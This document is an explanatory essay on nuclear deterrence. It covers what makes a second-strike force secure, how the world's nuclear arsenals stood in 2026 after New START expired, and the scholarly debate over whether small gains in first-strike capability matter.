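# Secure second-strike forces and small gains in first-strike capability: does the nuclear revolution still hold?

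## What makes a retaliatory force secure

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat depends on weapons that would survive the strongest attack the enemy could make and still work afterward. Fifty bombs may be enough if the enemy cannot find them, whereas even a thousand are of little use if they sit in one depot that it can hit. A first strike is a nuclear attack that one side makes before the other has used its nuclear weapons, and a second strike is the reply. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force.

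Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a rival could destroy 80 percent of them in a surprise attack, leaving 40. Over some years the rival buys better sensors and more accurate missiles, until it could destroy 90 percent, leaving 20. Those 20 warheads could still destroy 20 cities, so the rival might see no more reason to attack than before. But the improvement of ten percentage points has halved the force that would survive to retaliate, and neither government knows where the improvement will stop. The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that changes of this size matter very little once both sides have secure second strikes. Other scholars disagree, some because they doubt that a force's survival is ever permanently assured, and some because they think small gains are dangerous even when they do not allow a disarming strike.

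Both camps use the same terms. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, as opposed to its cities. A state that strikes first has a strong reason to aim at weapons, because each one it destroys can't be used against it. The victim threatens cities instead, because it has few warheads left and many of the attacker's launchers are already empty. A disarming strike (or "splendid first strike") is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in any meaningful way. Damage limitation is a less ambitious aim, in which the attacker expects retaliation but tries to reduce the harm by destroying or intercepting some of the victim's weapons. In the example above, reducing the surviving warheads from forty to twenty is damage limitation.

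A secure retaliatory force must be able to inflict unacceptable damage, which is harm that the attacker believes no gain from attacking would justify. The defender can only guess at this level because it depends on a foreign leader's judgement. Two states are mutually vulnerable, a condition also known as mutual assured destruction, when each could inflict unacceptable damage on the other no matter who struck first. Crisis stability is a narrower condition, in which neither side would gain by striking first even if it expected war. Two mutually vulnerable states can still have poor crisis stability if each believes it would suffer much less by striking first.

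### How a force survives

Hardening means protecting a missile from a nearby nuclear explosion, in practice by putting it in a buried concrete silo with a heavy lid. The attacker must then land a warhead close to the silo, and a careful attacker will send two in case one fails. But silos can't move, and satellites can map them. The United States keeps all its land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos. Kristensen and Korda (2026) count 400 of these missiles in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Russia and China keep part of their land-based forces in silos.

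A silo is a more valuable target when the missile inside carries more warheads. Since the Cold War several states have fitted missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Suppose two rivals have 100 silos each, with ten warheads on every missile. One side could fire twenty missiles, aim two warheads at each of the other's silos, and threaten 1,000 warheads while keeping eighty missiles in reserve. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice what the attacker has. This is why Kristensen and Korda describe MIRVs as a source of pressure to fire early in a crisis. American ICBMs now carry one warhead each, while Russia's heaviest, the SS-18, can carry up to ten.

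Movement protects a missile by making its last known position out of date. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. Once it has left its garrison, an attacker has to find it and hit it before it drives off. Russia deploys its Yars and Topol-M missiles in silos and on vehicles. China has roughly 130 mobile launchers for ICBMs, and India, Pakistan and North Korea also rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail. The United States has no mobile ICBMs. Bombers also survive by moving, if they take off in time, and unlike missiles they can turn back.

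Submarines are the main nuclear forces that survive by hiding. A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and can stay undetected for weeks or months. The United States has fourteen, Russia thirteen, China six, and Britain and France four each, while India has launched four and is still bringing them into service. About 970 of the 1,770 deployed US warheads are on submarines. Only submarines at sea are protected this way, because a submarine in port is a large target in a known location.

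Britain's nuclear forces at present consist only of submarines, and at least one is on patrol at all times. About 40 of its 225 warheads are at sea on a given day. A surprise attack that destroyed every British warhead in port and in storage would eliminate 82 percent of the stockpile but miss the warheads Britain counts on for retaliation. With one submarine on patrol, the attacker could not then make a small gain, such as from 82 percent to 85. The share destroyed would rise to 100 percent if the attacker found and sank the submarine, and would otherwise stay at 82.

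A state can also make its force more secure by adding aim points, because an attacker must then use more warheads, and more of the aim points will survive at any given rate of destruction. Even empty launchers draw warheads if the attacker cannot tell which ones are empty. China has built three new fields of silos, and Kristensen and Korda list 320 launchers for the missile that goes into them. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100. An attacker that did not know which silos were loaded would have to aim at all of them.

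Launch on warning means firing missiles when an attack is detected, before it lands. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a government can use part of that time to launch its own missiles from their silos. It needs satellites to spot the rocket plumes and radars to confirm the detection. Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they must keep missiles on high alert so that they can launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them Russian or American. China appears to be following their example. According to the US Department of Defense, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, though Beijing has repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

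Strictly speaking, a force that depends on launch on warning does not have a secure second strike, because it cannot absorb an attack and then retaliate. Its missiles must leave their silos before the attacker's warheads arrive, which gives leaders only a few minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

Weapons that survive an attack are useless without an order to fire them. Leaders learn of an attack and order retaliation through a command system of sensors, people and communications, which can be the most fragile part of the force. Governments protect it with buried and airborne command posts, several separate radio links, and rules about who can order retaliation if the leader is dead. Orders are harder to send to submarines because the depth that hides them also blocks most radio signals.

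### Three ways to defeat a second strike

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation can destroy its opponent's weapons before launch, block the order to fire them, or intercept them in flight.

To destroy a state's retaliatory weapons, an attacker must find them, reach them in time and hit them hard enough. The attacking weapons need not be nuclear. During the May 2025 war between India and Pakistan, India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, although both governments took care to keep the conflict conventional. An attacker could block the order to retaliate by killing the leaders, cutting communications, or blinding or corrupting the sensors. It could also use missile defences to intercept the missiles after launch. States usually counter missile defences with more missiles, more warheads on each, decoys, and warheads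 that manoeuvre.

The three combine by multiplication. Let *N* be the number of warheads the defender owns, *s* the share that survives the attack, *c* the share of the survivors that receives a valid order, and *p* the share of the fired warheads that gets past the defences. The number that arrives is then

*N* × *s* × *c* × *p*.

If an attacker destroys 80 percent of the 200 warheads in the earlier example, 40 survive. If the launch order reaches three-quarters of these, the defender fires 30. If missile defences then stop a third of those, 20 arrive. The attacker has halved the retaliation from 40 warheads to 20 without destroying any more weapons on the ground.

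The formula gives an average, which can mislead if read as a forecast. Command failure in particular may be all or nothing. If the only person who can give the order is dead and nobody has replaced her, *c* is close to zero for the whole force at once, and an average of three-quarters may not match any possible outcome.

### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired American and Russian warheads, plus a few French ones, awaiting dismantling. They count warheads as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

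| State | Military stockpile | Deployed | Main forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, some bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, first submarines |
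| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Aircraft, land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, probably submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |

These figures are estimates, and some are rough. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than in the table. North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled fewer. The Chinese and Indian figures for deployed warheads are based partly on private remarks by US officials and on inference from submarine patrols.

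Whether a state keeps its warheads on its launchers affects how well its force would survive an attack. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its launchers, Israel is believed to do the same, and China does so with the great majority of its warheads. Such a state must mount warheads on missiles before it can retaliate, and an attacker who struck without warning could target the storage sites as well as the launchers. A slow-building crisis would give the state time to disperse its force. China and India both seem to be moving gradually away from this practice, with a few warheads on submarines or, in China's case, possibly on mobile missiles during exercises.

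Most of the arsenals are growing or soon will be. China's stockpile grew by about 20 warheads during 2025, which is relevant to whether governments respond to changes in an opponent's capabilities. Britain has raised its self-imposed ceiling from 225 warheads to 260. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would increase its stockpile and stop disclosing its size. Britain had already stopped disclosing the size of its own.

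### What limits remain after New START

No treaty now caps the size of any of these arsenals. The last one that did was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. (The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it could carry, which is mainly why the deployed figures in the table are above 1,550.) The Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the caps.

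In 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but Beijing refused to join. The day after the limits expired, the Kremlin's spokesman dismissed talk of an informal extension and said that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). No extension followed. Russian officials have since said that they will stay within the central limits as long as the United States does. Lewis (2026) notes in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally answered.

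The United States and Russia could each exceed the old warhead limit by loading more warheads onto their existing missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 2,700 warheads assigned to its land- and sea-based missiles, of which about 1,370 are loaded, and that Russia has about 2,020 assigned, of which about 1,600 are loaded.

The presidents of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals. Lewis has proposed that each of the three pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By his count, all of them already do. The United States had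 659 and Russia had 540 at their last exchange of data in September 2022, and China had about 492 in 2025, or 642 if it loaded every launcher it has. The pledge remains a proposal and would not limit warhead numbers.

Washington and Moscow still carry out some Cold War measures, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations in *From declaration to feasibility*, including advance notice of certain missile launches and round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. Russia and China also have a launch-notification agreement, but China and the United States do not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all three to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race, but it sets no numerical limits on their arsenals. The end of New START also ended the declarations in which Washington and Moscow told each other, and in part the public, how many strategic weapons they had deployed, so outside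 analysts now have less to check their estimates of those forces against.

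## The view that small gains do not matter

With no treaty limits left, the large nuclear powers are free to seek better ways of destroying one another's weapons. The theory of the nuclear revolution implies that they would gain very little from doing so as long as second-strike forces remain secure.

The idea goes back to Bernard Brodie, an American strategist. J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the physicists who had developed the atomic bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A state that expected atomic bombs on its own cities would know that even victory would bring more destruction than Germany had suffered in the Second World War, and no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation was enough to deter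 an attacker, as was the mere belief that there was a good chance. It would therefore make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than the other. Brodie thought the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

He did not think the bomb would have this effect by itself. He warned that it would encourage aggression wherever a state could use it without fear of retaliation, and he looked for situations in which that fear would be weakest. One was a secret monopoly, which a state might acquire by cheating on a ban. Another was a big lead in the aircraft and rockets that carry the bombs. But he expected such a lead to lose its value at "a certain common level, beyond which additional development may matter little." Much of the later theory is an attempt to explain why such a level should exist.

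Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the most complete attempt to defend this view. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he objected that American strategists were still using theories from before the nuclear age. Destroying as much of the enemy's striking force as possible makes sense in a conventional war, because an army that has lost half its tanks is much less dangerous, but destroying half of a large nuclear arsenal might not save a single city. Jervis developed the theory further in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which he and several other scholars reassessed thirty years later in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*.

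Jervis's book begins with the claim that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, which he meant to apply only where both sides have secure second strikes. He also insisted that mutual assured destruction is "a fact, not a policy." Many presidents have planned limited strikes on military targets, but American cities remain exposed whatever the plan. Two of Jervis's opponents, Paul Nitze and Colin Gray, had defined winning as ending the war in a better position than the enemy. By their standard, a country that lost twenty cities while its enemy lost a hundred would have won. Jervis asked whether that country would regret having fought.

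### Why retaliation is hard to escape

The theory's proponents have four reasons for thinking that a secure second strike will stay secure. The simplest is that a few surviving weapons are enough. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who defends most of the theory, estimates that a retaliating state would need to hit between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down a large country's society. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. Either would have had to destroy more than 98 percent of the other's warheads to leave it with fewer than 200.

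Some proponents think that far less than this would deter. Minimum deterrence is the view that a small force is enough if it can reliably destroy a few cities. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, believed that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one," a line that The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes in order to criticise. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes a long-running disagreement. Optimists think that a threat to a couple of cities is plenty, while pessimists point out that deterrence also has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. The answer affects how much small gains matter. An attacker that cuts the number of surviving warheads from forty to twenty achieves almost nothing if two are enough to deter, but removes the defender's whole margin if it takes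 twenty.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave a further reason for not counting weapons. The longer-range guns of the British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete because battleships had to fight each other. A missile only has to reach its target, so an old one is still useful after the enemy has built a better one. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. There is arguably another, since an enemy can aim its better missiles at the silo where the old one sits, so the comparison with battleships works best for weapons that the enemy cannot find.

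The attacker must also destroy all or nearly all of the defender's weapons. Press, who doubts that today's forces will stay survivable, accepts that this has made disarming strikes very difficult. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and destructive enough that missing even a few could be catastrophic, and missile defences let some warheads through. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would still have a 63 percent chance of missing at least one, if the outcomes were independent. It would also have to use different methods against silos, submarines and mobile launchers at nearly the same moment. An attack that reached the silos well before the bomber bases would give the bombers time to leave. A breakthrough against one part of a varied force may therefore do little to reduce the danger from the rest.

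A state can test its missiles over an ocean and practise following submarines in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse a whole disarming strike against an enemy's real forces. Jervis notes that American planners during the Cold War could not safely assume that their own sensors and weapons would work as well as intended while the Soviet ones worked as badly as the planners hoped. Better accuracy does not remove this doubt, because the attacker may still not know about a submarine at sea. The attacker also needs to be very sure of success. If a leader thinks that losing several cities would be a hundred times worse than giving way in the dispute, even a 90 percent chance of a perfect strike is far too low, and the chance would have to be above 99 percent.

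Doubt about whether a first strike would succeed affects the defender as well. Jervis accepts that Soviet planners, who also had to assume the worst, were not paranoid to worry about a disarming strike. Such doubt might keep two governments from attacking each other without making either feel safe.

The remaining reason is that a defender can restore its position cheaply. In the earlier example, the defender with 200 warheads could raise the number of survivors from twenty back to forty by building another 200, or it might find it cheaper to hide the ones it has. Jervis argued in 1989 that neither superpower would let the other gain what might be a decisive advantage, since nuclear arms were not so expensive and the American lead in technology was not so great. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons made security possible at reasonable cost.

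This is the weakest of the four. It requires a defender that is rich, technically capable and attentive, and Jervis later conceded that he and Waltz had assumed both superpowers could easily keep their forces secure. He wrote that declassified records had since shown this was not true of the Soviet Union. Press and his co-author Keir Lieber go further and say that, according to the theory, an arsenal that becomes survivable stays survivable. Glaser thinks this is overstated if they mean that a superpower could ignore its rival's progress and lose nothing. He thinks the theory supports the claim that two capable superpowers that keep responding to each other will both remain able to retaliate, without very intense competition. So a small gain by the attacker may still cost the defender money, even if it does not make war more likely.

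### How a crisis turns on resolve

If neither side can win a nuclear war, it is not obvious how either can use nuclear weapons to get its way. Jervis adopted the answer of Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist. In July 1961, during a crisis with the Soviet Union over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that any American use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk of general war rather than to win the battle. "Destroying the target is incidental to the message the detonation conveys," Schelling wrote. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, noted on the memo that it had made a "deep impression" on the president.

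In a crisis of this kind neither government has to threaten to start an all-out war on purpose, which would be hard to believe. It takes steps that might cause one by accident or loss of control, and waits to see who backs down. Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking. Suppose a government values what is in dispute at *V* and would lose *L* in a nuclear war. It should be willing to accept a risk of war up to about

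*V* / *L*.

If *L* is a hundred times *V*, the limit is 1 percent. A rival that would lose as much in a war, but values the prize three times as highly, can accept a 3 percent risk and should be able to hold out longer. The number of warheads affects the limit only through *L*. If a leader thinks that losing twenty cities is about as bad as losing forty, halving the enemy's surviving warheads barely changes *L* or the balance of resolve. But a leader who thinks that half the loss is half as bad should accept twice the risk. The theory depends on leaders thinking in the first way. Glaser makes the more cautious claim that a state's bargaining advantage is likely to be small as long as it remains highly vulnerable.

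Jervis expected contests of resolve to favour the state defending the status quo. The defender usually values what it has more than the challenger values taking it. The challenger also has to start the crisis, and even a limited demand raises the question of what it will demand next. Waltz too presumed that a state fighting for its own territory would have the stronger will. This is one reason the theory predicts caution rather than constant blackmail, although Jervis thought tests of resolve were dangerous in themselves.

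Jervis also admitted that the size of a nuclear force could matter, because what deters a government depends on its own beliefs, not its rival's calculations. If Soviet leaders thought a larger American force would make an American president bolder, that force would have political value even if it had no military use. But Jervis saw that American officials who wanted superiority because it might impress the Soviets were helping to create the belief they worried about.

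### A small force and an uncertain attacker

For years China relied on a looser standard of deterrence than the superpowers did. According to Press, it kept a vulnerable arsenal and considered assured retaliation unnecessary. Press quotes the political scientist Avery Goldstein on the underlying logic, which is that a nuclear-armed state need not convince an aggressor that retaliation is certain or even likely, "only that it is possible." Brodie made a similar argument in 1946, although he wanted a good chance of retaliation rather than a bare possibility.

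Under this approach, the attacker's ignorance partly substitutes for the large numbers that protect a superpower's force. An attacker that believes its rival has thirty missiles, and thinks it can find them all, may still worry that there are thirty-two or that a launcher moved last night. Small gains in accuracy or in the number of attacking warheads would hardly affect these worries, because the missiles were already easy to destroy once found. Better information could reduce them a great deal. If the attacker became confident that it knew where every launcher was, the rival would have no large reserve to fall back on, so a small force of this kind may tolerate small gains well but large ones very badly.

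Press lists Bundy and Waltz among those who believe that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. Austin Long, an adviser to the US Joint Staff, observes in the roundtable that most American leaders were unwilling to rely on risk alone while they were responsible for the outcome, and that Bundy was among those who later emphasised the deterrent power of any degree of nuclear risk.

The historical record gives the idea some support. Stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers several times, and Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds that they never carried one out, even though the survival of the smaller arsenals was always uncertain. But he attributes much of this restraint to other factors, above all the smaller state's conventional forces, but also alliances, norms and geography. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much deterrence the uncertainty provided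 on its own.

Other governments have not been willing to depend on the mere possibility of retaliation. Press writes that the United States and Russia have always based their postures on assured destruction, and that the remaining nuclear powers seem to agree that possible retaliation is not enough. He adds that China began building a force capable of assured destruction as it became more powerful and more active abroad. This shows that governments want a wider margin when they can get one, but not that the narrower margin was failing to deter.

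### What the theory explains and what it predicts

The arguments so far explain why leaders avoid attacking a state that can retaliate. Jervis predicted much more. He wrote in 1989 that if nuclear weapons had the influence they should have, the superpowers would be at peace and have few crises, neither would press its advantages to the limit, and the status quo would be easy to maintain. Political outcomes would also have little to do with the nuclear or the conventional balance.

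Waltz also predicted that countries relying on nuclear retaliation would have one less reason to fight for territory. A country that relies on conventional defence wants land because distance slows an invader. France and Germany both planned to attack at the start of the First World War, and Waltz thought a wish for security alone would have been reason enough for Germany to do so. A country that relies on nuclear retaliation does not need the extra land for defence. The prediction does not cover states that want territory for other reasons, such as a claim to people or places across a border.

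The prediction of less arms racing also assumes that both sides expect to remain mutually vulnerable. Jervis wrote that a shield against nuclear attack was impossible "in this century if not forever," and Glaser points out that the difference matters. States have little reason to compete if an effective defence will never be possible, but if one might be possible in a decade or two, a government has good reason to start work on it and its rival has good reason to worry. Even a small chance that mutual vulnerability will end could justify considerable spending. Glaser names arms racing as a possible exception, but he expects most of Jervis's predictions to survive this kind of doubt, because leaders in a crisis would still face destruction that day.

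Glaser does not think doubt about the future forces a state to seek the ability to disarm its rival. The state can compete to protect its own retaliatory force without threatening its rival's. He also applies the theory only to pairs of states that are mutually vulnerable. The United States might be right to build defences against North Korea even if it would be wrong to build them against Russia.

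James Schlesinger, a US secretary of defense during the Cold War, argued that if the nuclear balance is not delicate and large differences in forces are tolerable, then new American capabilities will not upset the balance or start an arms race, and the critics have no reason to object to them. Jervis recognised that this was a problem for the theory and admitted that he had not given it his full attention. He could call the new weapons wasteful without contradicting himself, but he also called them dangerous, because they might encourage arms races and a false belief that leaders could control a nuclear war. That means a gain with no military value can still do harm if governments misunderstand it. A theory in which leaders misunderstand their own weapons is partly advice about what they should do and only partly a description of what they do. Jervis acknowledged this in the roundtable, saying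 that he had given the advice because American policy troubled him, and that he had played down how far officials were from following it because he wanted to persuade them.

### Allies and smaller wars

During the Cold War the United States promised to defend its European allies, and its officials believed that the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces. To keep the promise, Washington might have had to use nuclear weapons first. But a Soviet leader might doubt that any president would do so if it would lead to the destruction of American cities. If the theory of the nuclear revolution is right, this problem appears to be worse, because the threat becomes less believable as mutual destruction becomes more certain. Waltz wrote that a decision to use nuclear weapons may be a decision to commit suicide, which was why he thought that only a national government could be trusted to make it.

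Jervis replied that deterrence does not require a threat of deliberate all-out war. Any serious fighting in Europe would have carried some risk of getting out of control, even if Soviet leaders doubted an American president's nerve. The hardest case was West Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside East Germany and which Western troops could not have held against a determined attack. The Soviet Union threatened West Berlin's status from 1958 but never seized the city. Gavin gives nuclear weapons some of the credit, though he suspects that they also helped to cause the crisis, since the United States would have been unlikely to guarantee such an exposed city without them.

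Jervis acknowledged that this reply works only if some danger of unintended nuclear war remains. If each side were completely confident that nothing could escalate, the American promise to protect allies would lose its force, and Washington would have to behave more recklessly to restore it. But if escalation were too easy, an unwanted war might follow.

The other objection is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If both sides are confident that a conflict will not become nuclear, they may feel freer to fight a conventional war. Brodie made a similar point in 1946, when he wrote that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers "without preventing the political crises out of which wars generally develop" (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

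Glaser accepts that conventional war becomes more likely as the chance of nuclear escalation falls, but he thinks people often exaggerate this effect. Conventional war is still less likely than it would be if nuclear weapons did not exist, because the chance of escalation is never zero. A losing side might choose to use a few nuclear weapons, or somebody might fire one by mistake. During the Cold War, American analysts used the exaggerated version to argue for large conventional forces in Europe and for renewed nuclear superiority. Jervis thought both were unnecessary. Glaser agrees with his main point but suspects that he went too far in dismissing the value of strong conventional forces.

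The paradox has looked most convincing in South Asia. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, describes in the roundtable how scholars disagree about Pakistan's behaviour since its 1998 nuclear tests. Some argue that Pakistan has provoked India more often over the disputed region of Kashmir because its nuclear weapons make a large Indian response less likely. Others answer that it has gained nothing, as a proponent of the theory of the nuclear revolution would expect. After a crisis in February 2019, Tannenwald thought that both countries might be adopting deliberate escalation as a strategy. They fought again in May 2025. In Glaser's view, India and Pakistan had not yet clearly reached mutual vulnerability when he wrote, so their wars are better evidence about nuclear weapons in general than about the theory.

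## The view that the nuclear balance still matters

If India and Pakistan have not clearly reached mutual vulnerability, then owning nuclear weapons is not enough to produce it, and a state that has reached it might lose it again. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, made a similar argument when almost everyone writing on the subject thought a nuclear stalemate had already arrived. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he accepted that the United States could deter a Soviet attack in the 1960s, but only through "sustained intelligent effort."

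Wohlstetter's main example came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at around one in a million. Waltz later found it reassuring that an old missile can still reach its target. Wohlstetter had drawn the opposite lesson about old weapons, because one outdated atomic bomb could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

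He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Weapons that do well at one hurdle often do badly at another. A missile small enough to move or disperse easily, for example, has less room for decoys. A sensible enemy would plan its attack around whichever hurdle gave the defender most trouble.

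Wohlstetter also disputed two of the reasons for thinking that a secure force will stay secure. One was that the defender can restore its position cheaply. He estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years. A Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy the squadron if nothing else protected it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an early response that borrowed his title, concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal." But a defender at a ten-to-one cost disadvantage can't win by buying more of the same. Wohlstetter had warned against seeking safety in numbers alone and wanted forces that were harder to destroy.

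The other reason was the attacker's uncertainty. Wohlstetter thought that writers were confusing their own uncertainty with the enemy's. American analysts did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate they were, but Soviet planners did, and they could also choose when to strike. This is a fair reply to the argument that surprise attacks are unlikely because so much about them is unclear. It doesn't refute Jervis's argument, because an attacker that can't find a submarine is itself uncertain.

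He also doubted that a nuclear war would necessarily mean extinction for the side that started it. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Its leaders might see striking first as the lesser risk if they expected to lose fewer people than that and the alternative was defeat in a smaller war, revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an American attack. On this view, the number of cities that must be at risk to deter an attack depends on what leaders fear will happen if they hold back.

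Wohlstetter warned that the United States might be unable to deter a Soviet attack at critical moments in the 1960s. No attack came, and by the middle of the decade neither superpower could have disarmed the other. This outcome could support Brodie, who had expected the arms race to reach a level beyond which further progress mattered little, but it could equally support Wohlstetter, because Washington had spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos in the meantime. Under either interpretation, it remains unclear whether that level would hold without further effort.

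### Security that depends on technology

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that it would not. In 2006 they modeled a hypothetical American attack on Russia, using the kind of models that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was hopeless. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press 2016) recounts that in these models the attack could now destroy even Russia's large arsenal. They chose Russia because it was the hardest case for their thesis, and they thought other states could acquire the same accuracy. Such models show what happens if weapons and intelligence perform as specified, which Jervis said no planner could safely assume. The original article was worded cautiously, and Ludvik quotes its claim that the United States "could conceivably disarm" the long-range forces of Russia or China.

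Their general argument does not depend on that calculation. States protect their nuclear forces through hardening, concealment and redundancy (a large and varied force), and how well each works depends on the attacker's technology. Better accuracy reduces the value of hardening, and better sensors reduce the value of concealment. Washington and Moscow reduced their redundancy when they cut their arsenals after the Cold War. If technology and large numbers produced the stalemate, new technology and smaller numbers could end it. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, conclude that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent." Their Belfer Center policy brief of the same year, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates, for example, that a submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent.

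Proponents of this view also question the belief that any use of nuclear weapons would mean mass slaughter. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead that explodes high enough to produce very little fallout. If the silos are far from cities, the attacker might kill far fewer civilians than Cold War analysts assumed, and its leaders would have one less reason not to strike.

Schelling's theory of crises assumes mutual vulnerability, and Lieber and Press object that scholars still apply it to pairs of states that may not be mutually vulnerable. Capability would matter as much as resolve if one side could destroy nearly all of the other's weapons. That side's own loss in a war (*L* in the earlier formula) might then be small, so it could accept much greater risks over the same prize.

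The argument would also explain the arms racing and rivalry that Jervis thought the nuclear revolution should have ended. If an arsenal's survivability is temporary, a government that keeps competing may be acting sensibly. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, a talk to physicists, Lieber presented the vulnerability of arsenals as a clue to why rivalry persisted. He and Press expanded the work into a book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They write in the acknowledgments that they had planned a narrower book until colleagues at a workshop in Chicago persuaded them that their work was a critique of the whole theory.

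A difficulty with this explanation is that, by Lieber and Press's own account, a disarming strike had become impossible by the mid-1960s, yet the superpowers kept competing for another twenty-five years. They may have feared that the stalemate would end one day, which Glaser also accepts as a reason for some arms racing. Or they may have misunderstood their situation, as Jervis believed. The argument from technology shows that competition could have been reasonable, but judging whether it was requires evidence of what governments believed.

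In 2017, Lieber and Press opposed further US nuclear reductions, because a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves an attacker with fewer targets while the attacker's sensors, missile defences and conventional weapons keep improving. They also favoured better American counterforce. They thought restraint would gain little, since the United States would buy the same sensors and precise weapons for conventional wars anyway, and its rivals would react to them. By 2023, with China becoming a third major nuclear power, they were looking for a way to avoid a new arms race. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) recommended that Washington reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting enemy civilians, since a state that aims at cities does not need another warhead each time its rival builds another missile.

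Lieber and Press acknowledge limits to their thesis. The Belfer Center brief says that the most powerful countries should still be able to keep survivable forces, while weaker countries with smaller arsenals will struggle to do so. In 2016 Lieber and Press wrote that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given time and motivation. This brings them closer to Glaser than the title of their book implies. They don't deny that two capable superpowers can both stay able to retaliate, and they differ from him mainly over how hard and expensive that will be. Their thesis is much stronger for a country such as North Korea, which may be unable to respond at all.

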